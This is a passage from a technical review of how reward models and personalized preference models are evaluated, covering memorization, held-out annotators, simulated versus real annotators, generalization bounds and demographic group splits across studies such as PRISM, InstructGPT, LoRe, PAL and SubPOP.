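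To find out which kinds of pairs the models memorized, the researchers computed 84 features of each response, covering length and complexity, emotion, politeness, types of statement, refusals and disclaimers, and sycophancy. They added the datasets' records of who the annotator was, which AI model wrote the response and how strongly the annotator preferred it. They then trained a small neural network to predict the memorization scores from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and used a standard attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorization in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

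The reward models mostly memorized pairs on which people had a clear preference. In PRISM, the further apart a participant had rated two responses, the better the models did on the pair if they had trained on it. On unseen pairs, the gap in ratings made little difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, because a good model would apply general rules to the clear cases and memorize the difficult ones. Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method, which trained the models to score two responses further apart when the participant had rated them further apart. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the training method didn't do this. There, the researchers estimated the strength of preference from prompts that several people had judged.

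**The model that wrote the response.** In PRISM, the identity of the AI model that wrote a response (one of 21) contributed more to the predictions than any other group of features. The reward models ranked these 21 models in much the same order as the participants did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). When a participant preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they hadn't. The researchers conclude that the reward models associated certain writing styles with approval and memorized the exceptions.

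Imperfect judgment of quality could also explain the pattern. Some chatbots do write better answers, and a reward model that judged quality well but imperfectly would favor them and make more mistakes when a weaker chatbot won. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't establish causes. Withholding every response by some of the 21 chatbots would help to decide between the explanations, because a reward model that judged quality should stay accurate on unfamiliar chatbots' responses, while one that relied on familiar styles should not. Their split couldn't do this because it withheld people but not chatbots. The same 21 chatbots wrote the responses that the withheld people judged in PRISM, and a single model wrote every response in Community Alignment. The reward models' best held-out accuracy, 65% in PRISM and 72% in Community Alignment, was therefore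 measured on responses from familiar chatbots. The paper recommends that benchmarks hold out response-writing models or groups of users.

**Length and compliance.** On unseen pairs, the reward models did better when people had chosen the longer or more complex response. They had to memorize the cases where people chose the shorter one. They also did well when people preferred a response that complied with the request, but in PRISM they tended to get preferred refusals right only after training on them. A separate analysis of PRISM, based on how the original language model represented the responses before any reward training, found that the most heavily memorized pairs often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Pairs on which the reward models did moderately well, whether or not they had seen them, often concerned politically charged subjects. People disagree about which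 response is better on these subjects, and the reward models had no direct information about who was choosing.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed. The clearest difference was that almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which was meant to add less-educated people. The researchers think the models memorized how the dataset was built. But nearly everyone in the second wave had at most a secondary education, so the data can't separate an effect of the wave from an effect of education. Withholding whole users probably helped reveal the problem, because under an ordinary random split the models would have trained on other choices by the same people, which could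 have hidden it.

Verhoeven and colleagues built these small reward models from a language model with 1 billion parameters, and trained a number of parameters equal to about 2% of its total. They made three passes over the data to bring out memorization, although one pass gave the best held-out accuracy. As a check, they ran a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its memorization scores correlated strongly with the smaller model's, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorized slightly more and did only slightly better on unseen data. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters, and leading reward models are usually much larger than those they tested.

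### When a random split is the right test

A random split shows whether a model has learned anything beyond the individual pairs it trained on, so it is useful for deciding when to stop training. When Zhang and colleagues trained language models on PRISM prompts, they set aside a random 10% of the training prompts and kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on them. In their supervised training runs, this was always the version after the first pass.

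A random split is also the right test when the model will be used on data like its training data. Suppose a company employs a fixed panel of annotators to compare responses from one chatbot, and wants a reward model to fill in the comparisons the panel didn't get to. The people, the chatbot and the kinds of prompt will be the same as in training. A shortcut based on the chatbot's style would not reduce accuracy here, as long as nobody uses the scores to train the chatbot.

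A random split provides the baseline for claims about new people or new issues. If a model scores 72% on randomly held-out pairs and 64% on an issue absent from training, the 8-point drop is a first estimate of how much accuracy the model loses because the issue is unfamiliar. The two tests need training sets of the same size, and the researcher has to check that people's choices aren't less consistent on the new issue than on the others. Without the baseline, a score of 64% could mean that the model generalizes badly or that it predicts these annotators poorly on every issue.

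## Held-out annotators

A split by annotator holds out all the choices of some annotators, so the reward model is tested on people who supplied no training data. In the strict version, the model has no information about a held-out annotator, such as Ben, and can predict his choices only where he agrees with the people it trained on. Few-shot adaptation gives the model a few of Ben's answers, so it can also predict his choices where he disagrees with the majority, provided his tastes resemble some it found in training.

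### New annotators with no answers given

An early use of this split held out people who wrote text rather than people who judged it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language-understanding benchmarks written by crowdworkers. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions. The researchers withheld everything by five of the less active writers, trained the language model BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They did this for five such groups per benchmark. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points, though the individual figures are rough because the test sets had only about 44 to 131 questions. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy fell in about half the tests, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

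Accuracy could also drop because the withheld annotators wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took each benchmark's five most active annotators one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data, removing an equal number of other examples to keep its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the person's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which wouldn't happen if the questions were just hard. On MNLI, which has 400,000 examples by 380 people, accuracy barely changed. BERT could also identify the writers of many CommonsenseQA questions from the text alone. Geva and colleagues recommended that training and test sets share no annotators.

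This problem affects reward models less because AI systems usually write the responses. An annotator's writing style can still show in the prompt, which PRISM's participants wrote themselves. But the main reason to expect a drop is that new people may want different things.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how much less accurate a reward model is for annotators it wasn't trained on. They did this while developing OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split these annotators into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each group held out in turn. Given two responses, the model correctly predicted which one an annotator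 preferred 69.6% of the time for held-out annotators and 72.4% of the time for those in the training groups.

The paper's appendix seems to swap these figures. It gives the "inter- and intra-group" accuracies as 72.4% and 69.6% respectively, which would mean that the reward models predicted the choices of unseen annotators better than those of the annotators they were trained on. The main text describes 69.6% as a small decrease from 72.4%, so this is almost certainly a mistake in the appendix. Both figures are validation accuracies, according to the appendix, so the baseline is accuracy on new choices by annotators seen in training, as in a random split.

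The drop of 2.8 points is small, since the reward models kept 19.6 of the 22.4 points they had gained over guessing. Familiarity helped even though the models' input didn't identify who was choosing. Each training set had about 32 people, so each person supplied around 3% of the data, enough to pull the average that the model learned slightly toward their own tastes.

The held-out annotators had much in common with the annotators whose rankings trained the reward model, however. OpenAI hired all of them through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them in the same way, partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75%. They then worked from the same instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can generalize from some members of a selected and trained team to others. Ouyang and colleagues also hired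 other people from the same companies without screening them, but those people judged the finished chatbots' responses, which tests the chatbots' behavior rather than the reward model's accuracy.

PRISM's participants are a harder test because they come from 75 countries and judged conversations about subjects they chose themselves. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 21,474 preference pairs from 1,113 participants and tested it on 5,402 pairs from another 278. Its pair accuracy was 64.0%, about three points higher than a similar model with 0.5 billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues reached a close 65% on withheld PRISM participants with a 1-billion-parameter model. *P-GenRM* (2026) also suggests that size helps little on this dataset, reporting 63.3% for a fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% for one with 70 billion, though not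 necessarily on the same kind of split.

Raj also gives a pair accuracy of 68.3% on a set covering nearly all participants, including those whose choices trained the reward model. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the result on new people.

To show how much accuracy a model loses because people are new, a result such as 64% on new people must be compared with its accuracy on the people it was trained on. Bose and colleagues made this comparison while testing *LoRe*. They randomly divided 1,286 PRISM participants into two halves and trained an ordinary reward model, which scores responses the same way for everyone, on choices from the first half. It got 64.0% on new choices by these participants and 61.0% on choices by the second half. But a ready-made reward model fitted to neither half also did worse on the second, with 57.3% against 58.8% on the first. Up to half of the 3-point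 drop may therefore be unrelated to training.

The same comparison on human-judged summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 annotators in each half, shows no loss. With 150 training pairs per person, the ordinary reward model did 1.1 points better on new annotators than on familiar ones. The ready-made model also did 1.0 points better on the new annotators, so they were probably just slightly easier to predict.

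In these experiments, accuracy was between zero and three points lower for new annotators than for those in the training data. Most of what an ordinary reward model learns from one set of annotators also applies to others recruited in the same way. Most of its errors on new annotators are of a kind it also makes on the annotators it was trained on.

### How high could a shared model score?

Whether 69.6% is a good result depends on how often annotators agree. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues cite a rate of 73% among researchers in earlier work on summaries. An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that the noise ceiling is 73%. For a given preference pair, let $p$ be the share of people who choose the more popular response. Two people picked at random agree if they both choose it or both choose the other, which has probability

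$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A model that gives everyone the same scores does best by always predicting the more popular response, so its accuracy on a pair is at most $p$. The 73% is an average over many pairs, and the ceiling on the model's overall accuracy depends on how disagreement is spread among them.

| Spread of disagreement | Two people agree | Best shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair divides people 84 to 16 | 73% | 84% |
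| 46% of pairs are unanimous, 54% divide people evenly | 73% | 73% |

In the first case, solving the formula for 0.73 gives $p = (1+\sqrt{0.46})/2$, or about 0.84. In the second, 46% of the pairs are unanimous and 54% are evenly divided. Any two people agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, or 73% in total. The best model is also right 73% of the time, because it can only guess on the evenly divided pairs. Every other way of spreading the disagreement gives a ceiling between 73% and about 84%.

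In the second case, the 72.4% that InstructGPT's reward model scored on familiar annotators would be close to the highest possible accuracy, and its 69.6% on new annotators would be about three points below that maximum. In the first case, the maximum would be higher, 14 points above the model's score on new annotators. InstructGPT's data probably fall between the two cases, since some prompts have a clearly better answer and others come down to taste. Researchers can narrow the range by having many people judge the same pairs and averaging the majority shares they observe.

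The agreement rate is also how accurately one annotator's choices would predict another's. The reward model predicted new annotators' choices slightly less accurately than a randomly chosen annotator's choices would have.

A model that knows who is choosing can exceed this ceiling if people's disagreements are stable. The agreement rate can't show whether they are stable, because a pair that divides people evenly gives the same rate whether they hold firm and opposite preferences or choose at random. To find out, researchers have to ask the same person about the same pair twice.

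### Placing a new annotator among others

Few-shot adaptation assumes that people's preferences differ in a limited number of ways. If so, a model can learn these differences from the training annotators and then infer a new person's preferences from a handful of their answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, represent each annotator by an ideal point, meaning the position of the response that this person would like best. The simpler of their two designs works as follows:

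1. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small network maps these lists to points in a shared space. Training adjusts the map so that distances reflect what annotators treat as similar.
2. Training also finds a few prototypes, which are typical ideal points. Each annotator's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, with weights that can't be negative and add up to 1.
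3. The model predicts that an annotator will choose whichever response lies closer to their ideal point. The larger the difference in squared distance, the more confident the prediction.
4. For a new annotator, the researcher leaves the map and the prototypes as they are and fits only the weights.

Suppose the space is a line with prototypes at 0 and 10. If Ben's answers give him weights of 0.3 and 0.7, his ideal point is 7. A response at 6 is closer to that point than a response at 2, so the model predicts he will choose the response at 6. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, his ideal point would be 1 and the prediction would reverse. But if his true ideal point is 14, no weights can produce it, and the closest the model can place him is 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't generalize to people outside the region between the prototypes.

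Before Ben has answered anything, the training annotators' average weights can serve as a first guess at his, which makes the test strict again.

*LoRe* fits a new person's weights on shared scoring functions and has no ideal points. Bose and colleagues obtain these functions by taking a finished reward model and training only a final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into several scores instead of one. The reward features of Barreto and colleagues have almost the same design, except that a person's weights can be negative. If one feature is length, a negative weight represents a dislike of long responses, while *LoRe* would need a separate scoring function that favors short ones. Finding a new person's weights is then ordinary logistic regression, a simple statistical fit that works with little data.

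The shared features have to come from data that record who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators. They took a reward model trained on pooled choices and refit its last layer to ten answers from each new annotator. Refitting did not improve the model, apparently because pooling had removed the features on which people differed. Their own model, trained with each annotator's choices kept separate, was right about 70% of the time after the same ten answers.

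They also put the ten answers in the prompt for two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither did better than chance, but much stronger models have since replaced both.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) handles new annotators without further training. It builds a network linking annotators to the responses they preferred or rejected, and trains a model on it to give people who made similar choices similar positions, even if they are linked only through other people. To position a new annotator, it finds training annotators connected to them through preferred responses and averages those people's positions, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences better match the new annotator's answers. This requires people to have judged the same responses, so it wouldn't work on PRISM as it stands, where no two participants judged the same prompt.

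### Real and simulated people

These methods look far better on simulated annotators than on real ones. The figures below are pair accuracies in percent. The first row comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other rows come from Bose and colleagues, who ran *PAL* alongside their own method. The shared model is an ordinary reward model that doesn't use the new annotators' answers.

| Annotators | Method | Answers per new annotator | Familiar annotators | New annotators |
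|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, by summary length | *PAL* | 10 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| Simulated, by reward models | *LoRe* | 9 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| | Shared model | none used | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Real, Reddit summaries | *LoRe* | 50 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| | *PAL* | 50 | 64.4 | 63.8 |
| | Shared model | none used | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Real, PRISM | *LoRe* | about 4 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| | *PAL* | about 4 | 70.8 | 59.0 |
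| | Shared model | none used | 64.0 | 61.0 |

The first row also concerns Reddit summaries, but this version of the dataset replaces the annotators' actual choices with simulated ones based on length. Most of the simulated annotators always prefer the longer summary, and the rest always prefer the shorter one. To place a new annotator, *PAL* only has to find out which group they belong to, and ten answers are plenty for that. In terms of the earlier example, everyone here is either a shortness model or its opposite, so the 91.6% shows that the procedure can detect a surface preference.

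The experiment shows that testing only on training annotators can miss a failure to generalize to new people. A rival method that learns a separate representation for each training annotator scored 91.0% on those annotators, nearly as high as *PAL*, but only 55.3% on new ones, because it had no way to work out a representation for them.

In the second row, each simulated annotator's choices come from a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, and in this version of the test most annotators follow one of the ten closely. These annotators therefore have the structure that *LoRe* assumes, and they never contradict themselves. Both features make the task easier than it would be with people.

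On real annotators, the results are lower and less consistent. *LoRe* beats the shared model by only 2.4 points on new Reddit annotators, even with 50 answers from each. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that the most active annotators of these summaries mostly agree with the majority, which leaves little to personalize.

On PRISM, *PAL* did well on familiar participants, but on new ones it scored 2 points below the shared model, which ignores who the person is. Variational preference learning, which infers a person's position with a trained network, also scored below the shared model on new participants, at 58.2%. Bose and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves, so better tuning might have helped, but *PAL*'s result on new participants was far below the 91.6% it reached on simulated people.

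*LoRe*'s 71.0% accuracy on new PRISM participants is the most impressive result with real people, and also the most surprising. It is 10 points above the shared model, from an average of 3.87 answers per person. Four choices between two responses can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people, so such a gain requires most of the relevant differences among participants to fall into a few types. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers averaged over 20 random divisions of the participants. A swap control would test whether the gain comes from knowledge of each person. If the researchers fitted the weights to one participant's answers and used them to predict another's choices, accuracy should fall to about the level of the shared model. If it stayed near 71%, the gain would have to come from something else.

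Most of the other evidence comes from simulations. Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 annotators, divided evenly into two or four groups that each prioritize a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. A model can therefore handle a new annotator by identifying their group. More recently, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) evaluates personalized reward models on three benchmarks, all of which use constructed or simulated users.

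Simulating annotators lets researchers set how many there are and how much they disagree, and know the correct answer for each. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and had each simulated annotator either like or dislike each one, which allows for 8,192 different annotators. They tested on 500 new ones and found that 30 answers from each were enough for good predictions, however much the annotators disagreed, as long as the model had learned enough features. In a second experiment, they used eight or ten existing reward models in place of people and withheld one at a time. Reward features matched or beat the non-adaptive model in most cases after 50 answers. Unlike the simulated annotators, these reward models had learned from human choices, but each represents the average of many people. The researchers also removed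 the pairs on which two or fewer of the models disagreed with the majority, so the test covered only contested pairs.

A simulation can show that a method finds the differences built into the data, but only real people's choices can show whether their differences are as few and as stable. The political surveys discussed earlier give reason for doubt, because in them, stable views on single issues accounted for more of the variation in opinions than a general ideology did.

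Some of what a model learns about a real person may not concern their preferences. Raj used PRISM's 1-to-100 ratings to estimate two numbers for each participant: a baseline, because some people rate everything higher, and a slope, because some spread their ratings more widely. The method pulls both toward the population average when a participant has given few ratings. Adjusting for both reduced the typical error in predicting new ratings by 8.6%, but adjusting for the baseline alone reduced it by 7.5%. That part of the improvement reflects how people use a slider, since it appeared even when the reward model's scores had been shuffled so that they carried no information.

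The adjustment also cannot change which of two responses the model expects a person to prefer, because raising or stretching all of someone's scores leaves their order intact. Pair accuracy was the same with and without it. If a study reports only smaller errors in predicted ratings, its model could therefore appear to have learned people's individual preferences when it has mostly learned their rating habits. With around three ratings from a new person, the adjustment did worse than no personalization, but with five or more it was reliably better.

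### More people or more answers?

As the first section noted, Barreto and colleagues proved that more annotators can do what more answers from the same annotators can't. Their bound shows why. Let $m$ be the number of annotators, $n$ the number of choices from each, and $\ell$ the model's loss on a choice, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the average loss on the data and the average loss across the whole population is at most

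$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across one person's choices, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Adding annotators shrinks both terms. Adding choices per annotator shrinks only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term, because it gives a more precise picture of the same people without reducing the risk that they are unusual.

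Suppose the variance within people is 0.04 and the variance between them is 0.01. At 95% confidence, the bound takes these values:

| Annotators | Choices from each | Total choices | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Collecting a hundred times as much data from the same 100 people barely lowers the bound, while spreading the original amount of data over ten times as many people more than halves it. This bound applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. For a model trained on the data, the researchers prove a looser bound that also depends on how flexible the model is, but the numbers of annotators and choices enter it in the same way.

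Few-shot adaptation changes the calculation, because a model can't learn how people differ from one choice each. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified version of *PAL* that separates the two needs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error on new annotators grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training annotators, $D$ the length of the vector that describes a response, $K$ the number of prototypes, and $m$ now the number of choices per person. The first term is the error in the shared map and prototypes, and only more training annotators can reduce it. The second is the error in placing the new person. It depends on $K$ rather than the much larger $D$, so a few answers can be enough. If people vary more and the model needs four times as many prototypes, each new person has to give four times as many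 answers to keep the second term the same.

Both results assume that the new annotators come from the same population as the training annotators. Recruiting 10,000 people through one company reduces the error for the kind of person who works for that company, but neither bound applies to anyone else.

### Shared values or shared instructions?

When a reward model predicts new annotators well in a strict test, it has learned something the people in the pool have in common. That could be a value, but the shortness model also keeps its 82% on new annotators, and the majority-view model keeps its 90%. If several people judged the same prompts, splitting by annotator also leaves those prompts in both the training and test sets. A reward model can then memorize which response most people preferred and predict that the new annotator will prefer it too.

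Annotators in a professionally managed pool may also share instructions. Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators detailed written guidance, and the version for the final evaluations lists "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as an example of helpful behavior. An annotator who marks down a long response may be expressing a personal taste or following the rule, and the recorded choice would be the same either way. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to penalize length, and it would keep predicting new annotators' choices correctly as long as they worked from the same guidance.

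The guidance also changed during the project. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while producing training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A person whose values stayed the same could reasonably rank the same two responses in opposite orders in the two phases. Splitting the data by annotator wouldn't show whether the reward model had learned the person's priorities or the company's, but training on choices from one phase and testing on choices from the other would.

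Chen and colleagues similarly argue that, in datasets generally, strict rubrics make annotators' choices uniform, because those choices reflect the rubric's criteria instead of people's own preferences. On a widely used dataset of AI-generated images, *PAL* beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, which treats all annotators as the same person.

Screening could also produce uniformity, but the InstructGPT figures don't clearly show that it did. Unscreened annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for screened ones. The two groups may have judged different material, so the comparison is only suggestive. PRISM and Community Alignment are better sources on this question because their annotators were told to rely on their own opinions. Any agreement is therefore less likely to come from a rubric, although it could still come from a common background.

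Successful few-shot adaptation is evidence about differences between people. Instructions explain these differences less easily, since everyone received the same ones. If ten of Ben's answers on drug policy improve the prediction of his eleventh, the model has found something that sets him apart from others. This could equally be his concern for liberty, his position on drugs, or a liking for short answers. Any of these would improve the prediction, because the answers used for adaptation and testing concern the same issue.

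## Held-out demographic groups

A split by demographic group holds out every annotator who shares a characteristic, such as being over 65. The reward model trains on everyone else's choices, and the test measures how well it predicts the held-out group's choices. This is harder than predicting the choices of new annotators from the same pool, because the held-out group may differ systematically from the rest.

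### Three tests with similar names

Papers often report two easier tests in much the same terms. Suppose Ben is 70.

| Test | Ben's own choices | Choices by other people over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | in training | in training |
| New people from known groups | absent | in training |
| Held-out group | absent | absent |

Measuring accuracy by group shows whose judgments a model predicts badly. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a model that predicts each person's toxicity rating of a social media comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. A baseline that made the same prediction for everyone was off by an average of 0.83 points for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. A model that also used each annotator's identity and groups was off by 0.62 and 0.65. Both groups were in the training data, so the smaller gap doesn't show how accurate the model would be for a group that wasn't.

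*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) reports a similar breakdown for seven finished reward models. Yang had each model score the answer options of survey questions, turned the scores into a distribution, and compared it with each group's real answers. The models varied in how closely they matched people overall but largely agreed on which groups they matched best. This isn't a held-out test either, because Yang didn't control who supplied the training data.

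Some test sets mix annotators seen in training with new ones. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) splits five datasets by text and reports errors by demographic group. The overlap between training and test annotators ranges from 40% to 92%, so a low error for one group could come from training on other ratings by the same people.

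*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) reports a true held-out-group test. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict how offensive a person would find a text, given a description of that person. For each of five characteristics, they withheld one group from training, such as people aged 50 and over. The model did about as well on the withheld groups as on the others. Its predictions for the withheld groups were slightly better at the individual and group levels, but worse at the population level and less well calibrated.

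Such a result has three possible explanations. The model may have learned how people's backgrounds affect their ratings and applied this to new backgrounds. The descriptions may contribute little for any group, so the model loses little when a group is new. Or the withheld groups may be easier to predict. To rule out the third explanation, a researcher can train a second model on the same amount of data, including some people over 50, and test both models on the same remaining people over 50.

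An ordinary reward model can predict a held-out group's preferences only where the group agrees with the people in the training data, just as with a single new annotator.

### *Beyond Demographics*

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) tested whether a model can learn how people's demographics relate to their judgments. The researchers combined five datasets in which Americans rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The datasets contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B with a final layer that predicts a rating, much like a reward model's.

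Each version of the model was trained on one of four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with an ID number for the annotator, or the text with both the demographics and the ID. Each version was tested on two splits. The text split withheld texts but kept the same annotators in training and test data. The annotator split withheld annotators, though the same texts could appear in both training and test data.

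On the text split, demographic descriptions improved predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding the description to the ID made no substantial difference. On the annotator split, neither gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. The model had never seen the new annotators' ID numbers, so those couldn't have helped, but the descriptions could have, because many training annotators shared parts of them.

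This test used new people from groups the model had trained on. If a description doesn't help predict their preferences, it is unlikely to help with a group that was absent from training.

### Descriptions as name tags

The descriptions helped with known annotators because a rare combination of attributes identifies an individual. Suppose Ana is the only Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree in the dataset, and she finds most emails a little rude. The model can learn from her training ratings that this description goes with low politeness scores. This improves its predictions for Ana on new emails, but the model has learned only her habits, not how Asian women with graduate degrees generally rate emails.

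Demographic profiles that fit only one annotator are common in such data. Ten races, twelve age bands, three genders and four levels of education allow 1,440 combinations, but the offensiveness dataset has only 262 annotators.

To test this explanation, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose demographic combination was unique with annotators who had one of the most common combinations. In the intimacy dataset, for example, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. Descriptions helped most with the unique annotators and gave no consistent or substantial improvement for the common combinations. If the model had been learning what members of a group share, descriptions should have helped with the common combinations, where it had several people to learn from.

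The researchers also raise the possibility that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. That could explain the gains for unique annotators, but not the lack of gains for the common combinations.

### The ecological fallacy

Other research has found that demographic groups differ in how they rate texts, yet descriptions don't help. The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from facts about their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, though this isn't true of every white annotator.

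A large difference between groups can still be of little help in predicting individuals' preferences. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer a response that supports legal cannabis, and the two groups are the same size. A model that isn't given people's ages can be right at most 50% of the time, while one that is can reach 60% by predicting each group's majority choice. If the shares are 70% and 55%, age doesn't improve accuracy at all, because the majority in both groups prefers the same response. The best model predicts that response for everyone and is right 62.5% of the time.

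*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* reports an experiment on toxicity ratings by 5,002 people. The starting model had a separate final layer for each annotator. The researchers added a layer for each demographic group, shared by its members, and trained a control version with people assigned to groups at random. The score for women was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. None of the differences between the models was statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Every version was trained on each person's own ratings, so the experiment shows that group membership adds little when a model has those ratings, but not whether it helps the model predict the ratings of people whose ratings it hasn't seen.

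### Studies in which demographics helped

Two studies of the same toxicity data (107,620 comments and about 17,000 annotators) found that demographics do help. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) added descriptions of annotators to a language model's input. *Jury Learning* used learned numerical representations of individuals and groups. The figures are average errors on the 0-to-4 scale, so lower is better.

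| Information given to the model | *Jury Learning* | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Text and demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Text and ID | not reported | 0.92 |
| Text, demographics and ID | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | not reported | 0.69 |

Including demographics reduced the error by 0.09 in both studies. This agrees with *Beyond Demographics*, which also found gains when it split the data by text. Neither study contradicts that paper's result for new annotators, because both held out comments rather than people.

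The studies disagree about annotator IDs, which helped greatly in *Jury Learning* and *Beyond Demographics* but made predictions worse for Fleisig and colleagues. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model made poor use of labels that have no meaning as text. The amount of data may also matter. Their annotators rated about 20 comments each, while those in *Beyond Demographics* rated between 41 and 350 texts on average, depending on the task, which gave the model more chance to learn what each ID stood for.

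Identifying individual annotators could also explain part of the gain from descriptions in the work of Fleisig and colleagues. Their survey covered topics such as which online media people use and whether they consider toxic comments a problem. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of survey answers and demographics belonged to more than one annotator, so the full description nearly always identified a single person. No demographic attribute improved on the text-only model by itself, but combining several did.

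However, one of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. A model that received only race, social media use and the person's view on toxic comments had an error of 0.79, the same as with full demographics. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these three items, though the spread was very uneven, and many of the combinations couldn't have identified individual annotators. Two of the three items aren't demographic, and a person's view on whether toxic comments are a problem is close to what the model has to predict. This suggests that people's attitudes generalize better than their demographics do.

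### SubPOP

The strongest evidence that models can generalize to unseen groups comes from the survey model that Suh and colleagues trained on the American Trends Panel. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains the answers of 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. They tested the model on groups and questions that were both absent from training.

The researchers trained four language models. For one of them, Llama-2-7B, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the 22 groups' real answers from 0.173 to 0.106 on OpinionQA. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, the distance fell from 0.206 to 0.121. The model needed training on the full distribution of answers to improve this much. When the researchers trained it only on each group's most common answer, the distance on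 OpinionQA was 0.163.

Some groups are harder to measure than others because they have fewer respondents. To compare groups fairly, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and the noise floor training had closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}}{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{floor}}}$$

For people aged 65 and over, training reduced the distance from 0.195 to 0.115. The floor was 0.013, so training closed 44% of the gap (0.080 of 0.182).

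| Groups | Average gap closed |
|---|---|
| 22 groups in training | 46.7% |
| Four unseen age groups | 44.7% |
| All 23 unseen groups | 43.1% |

All three rows concern new questions, so the difference between them reflects only the groups. Leaving a group out of training lowered its result by two to four points on average. The weakest results were 28% for people whose race was recorded as "other" and 30% for Orthodox Christians. The researchers suspect that "other" covers people too varied for a model to infer their views from those of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents.

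SubPOP's unseen groups aren't strictly held out, though. The training data had no figures for people over 65, but it had figures for men and for women, who together made up 99% of respondents in one of the panel's surveys. Nearly everyone over 65 therefore contributed to the training data as a man or a woman. A strict test would also remove people over 65 from every other group's figures.

### The swap control

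A model may improve on unseen groups without using information about the group, if training teaches it how people in general respond and so brings its predictions closer to every group. In *PHORECAST* (2025), a dataset of responses to public health messages, training improved a model's accuracy on unseen groups by about 20%. But comparing the same model before and after training can't separate general learning from learning about groups.

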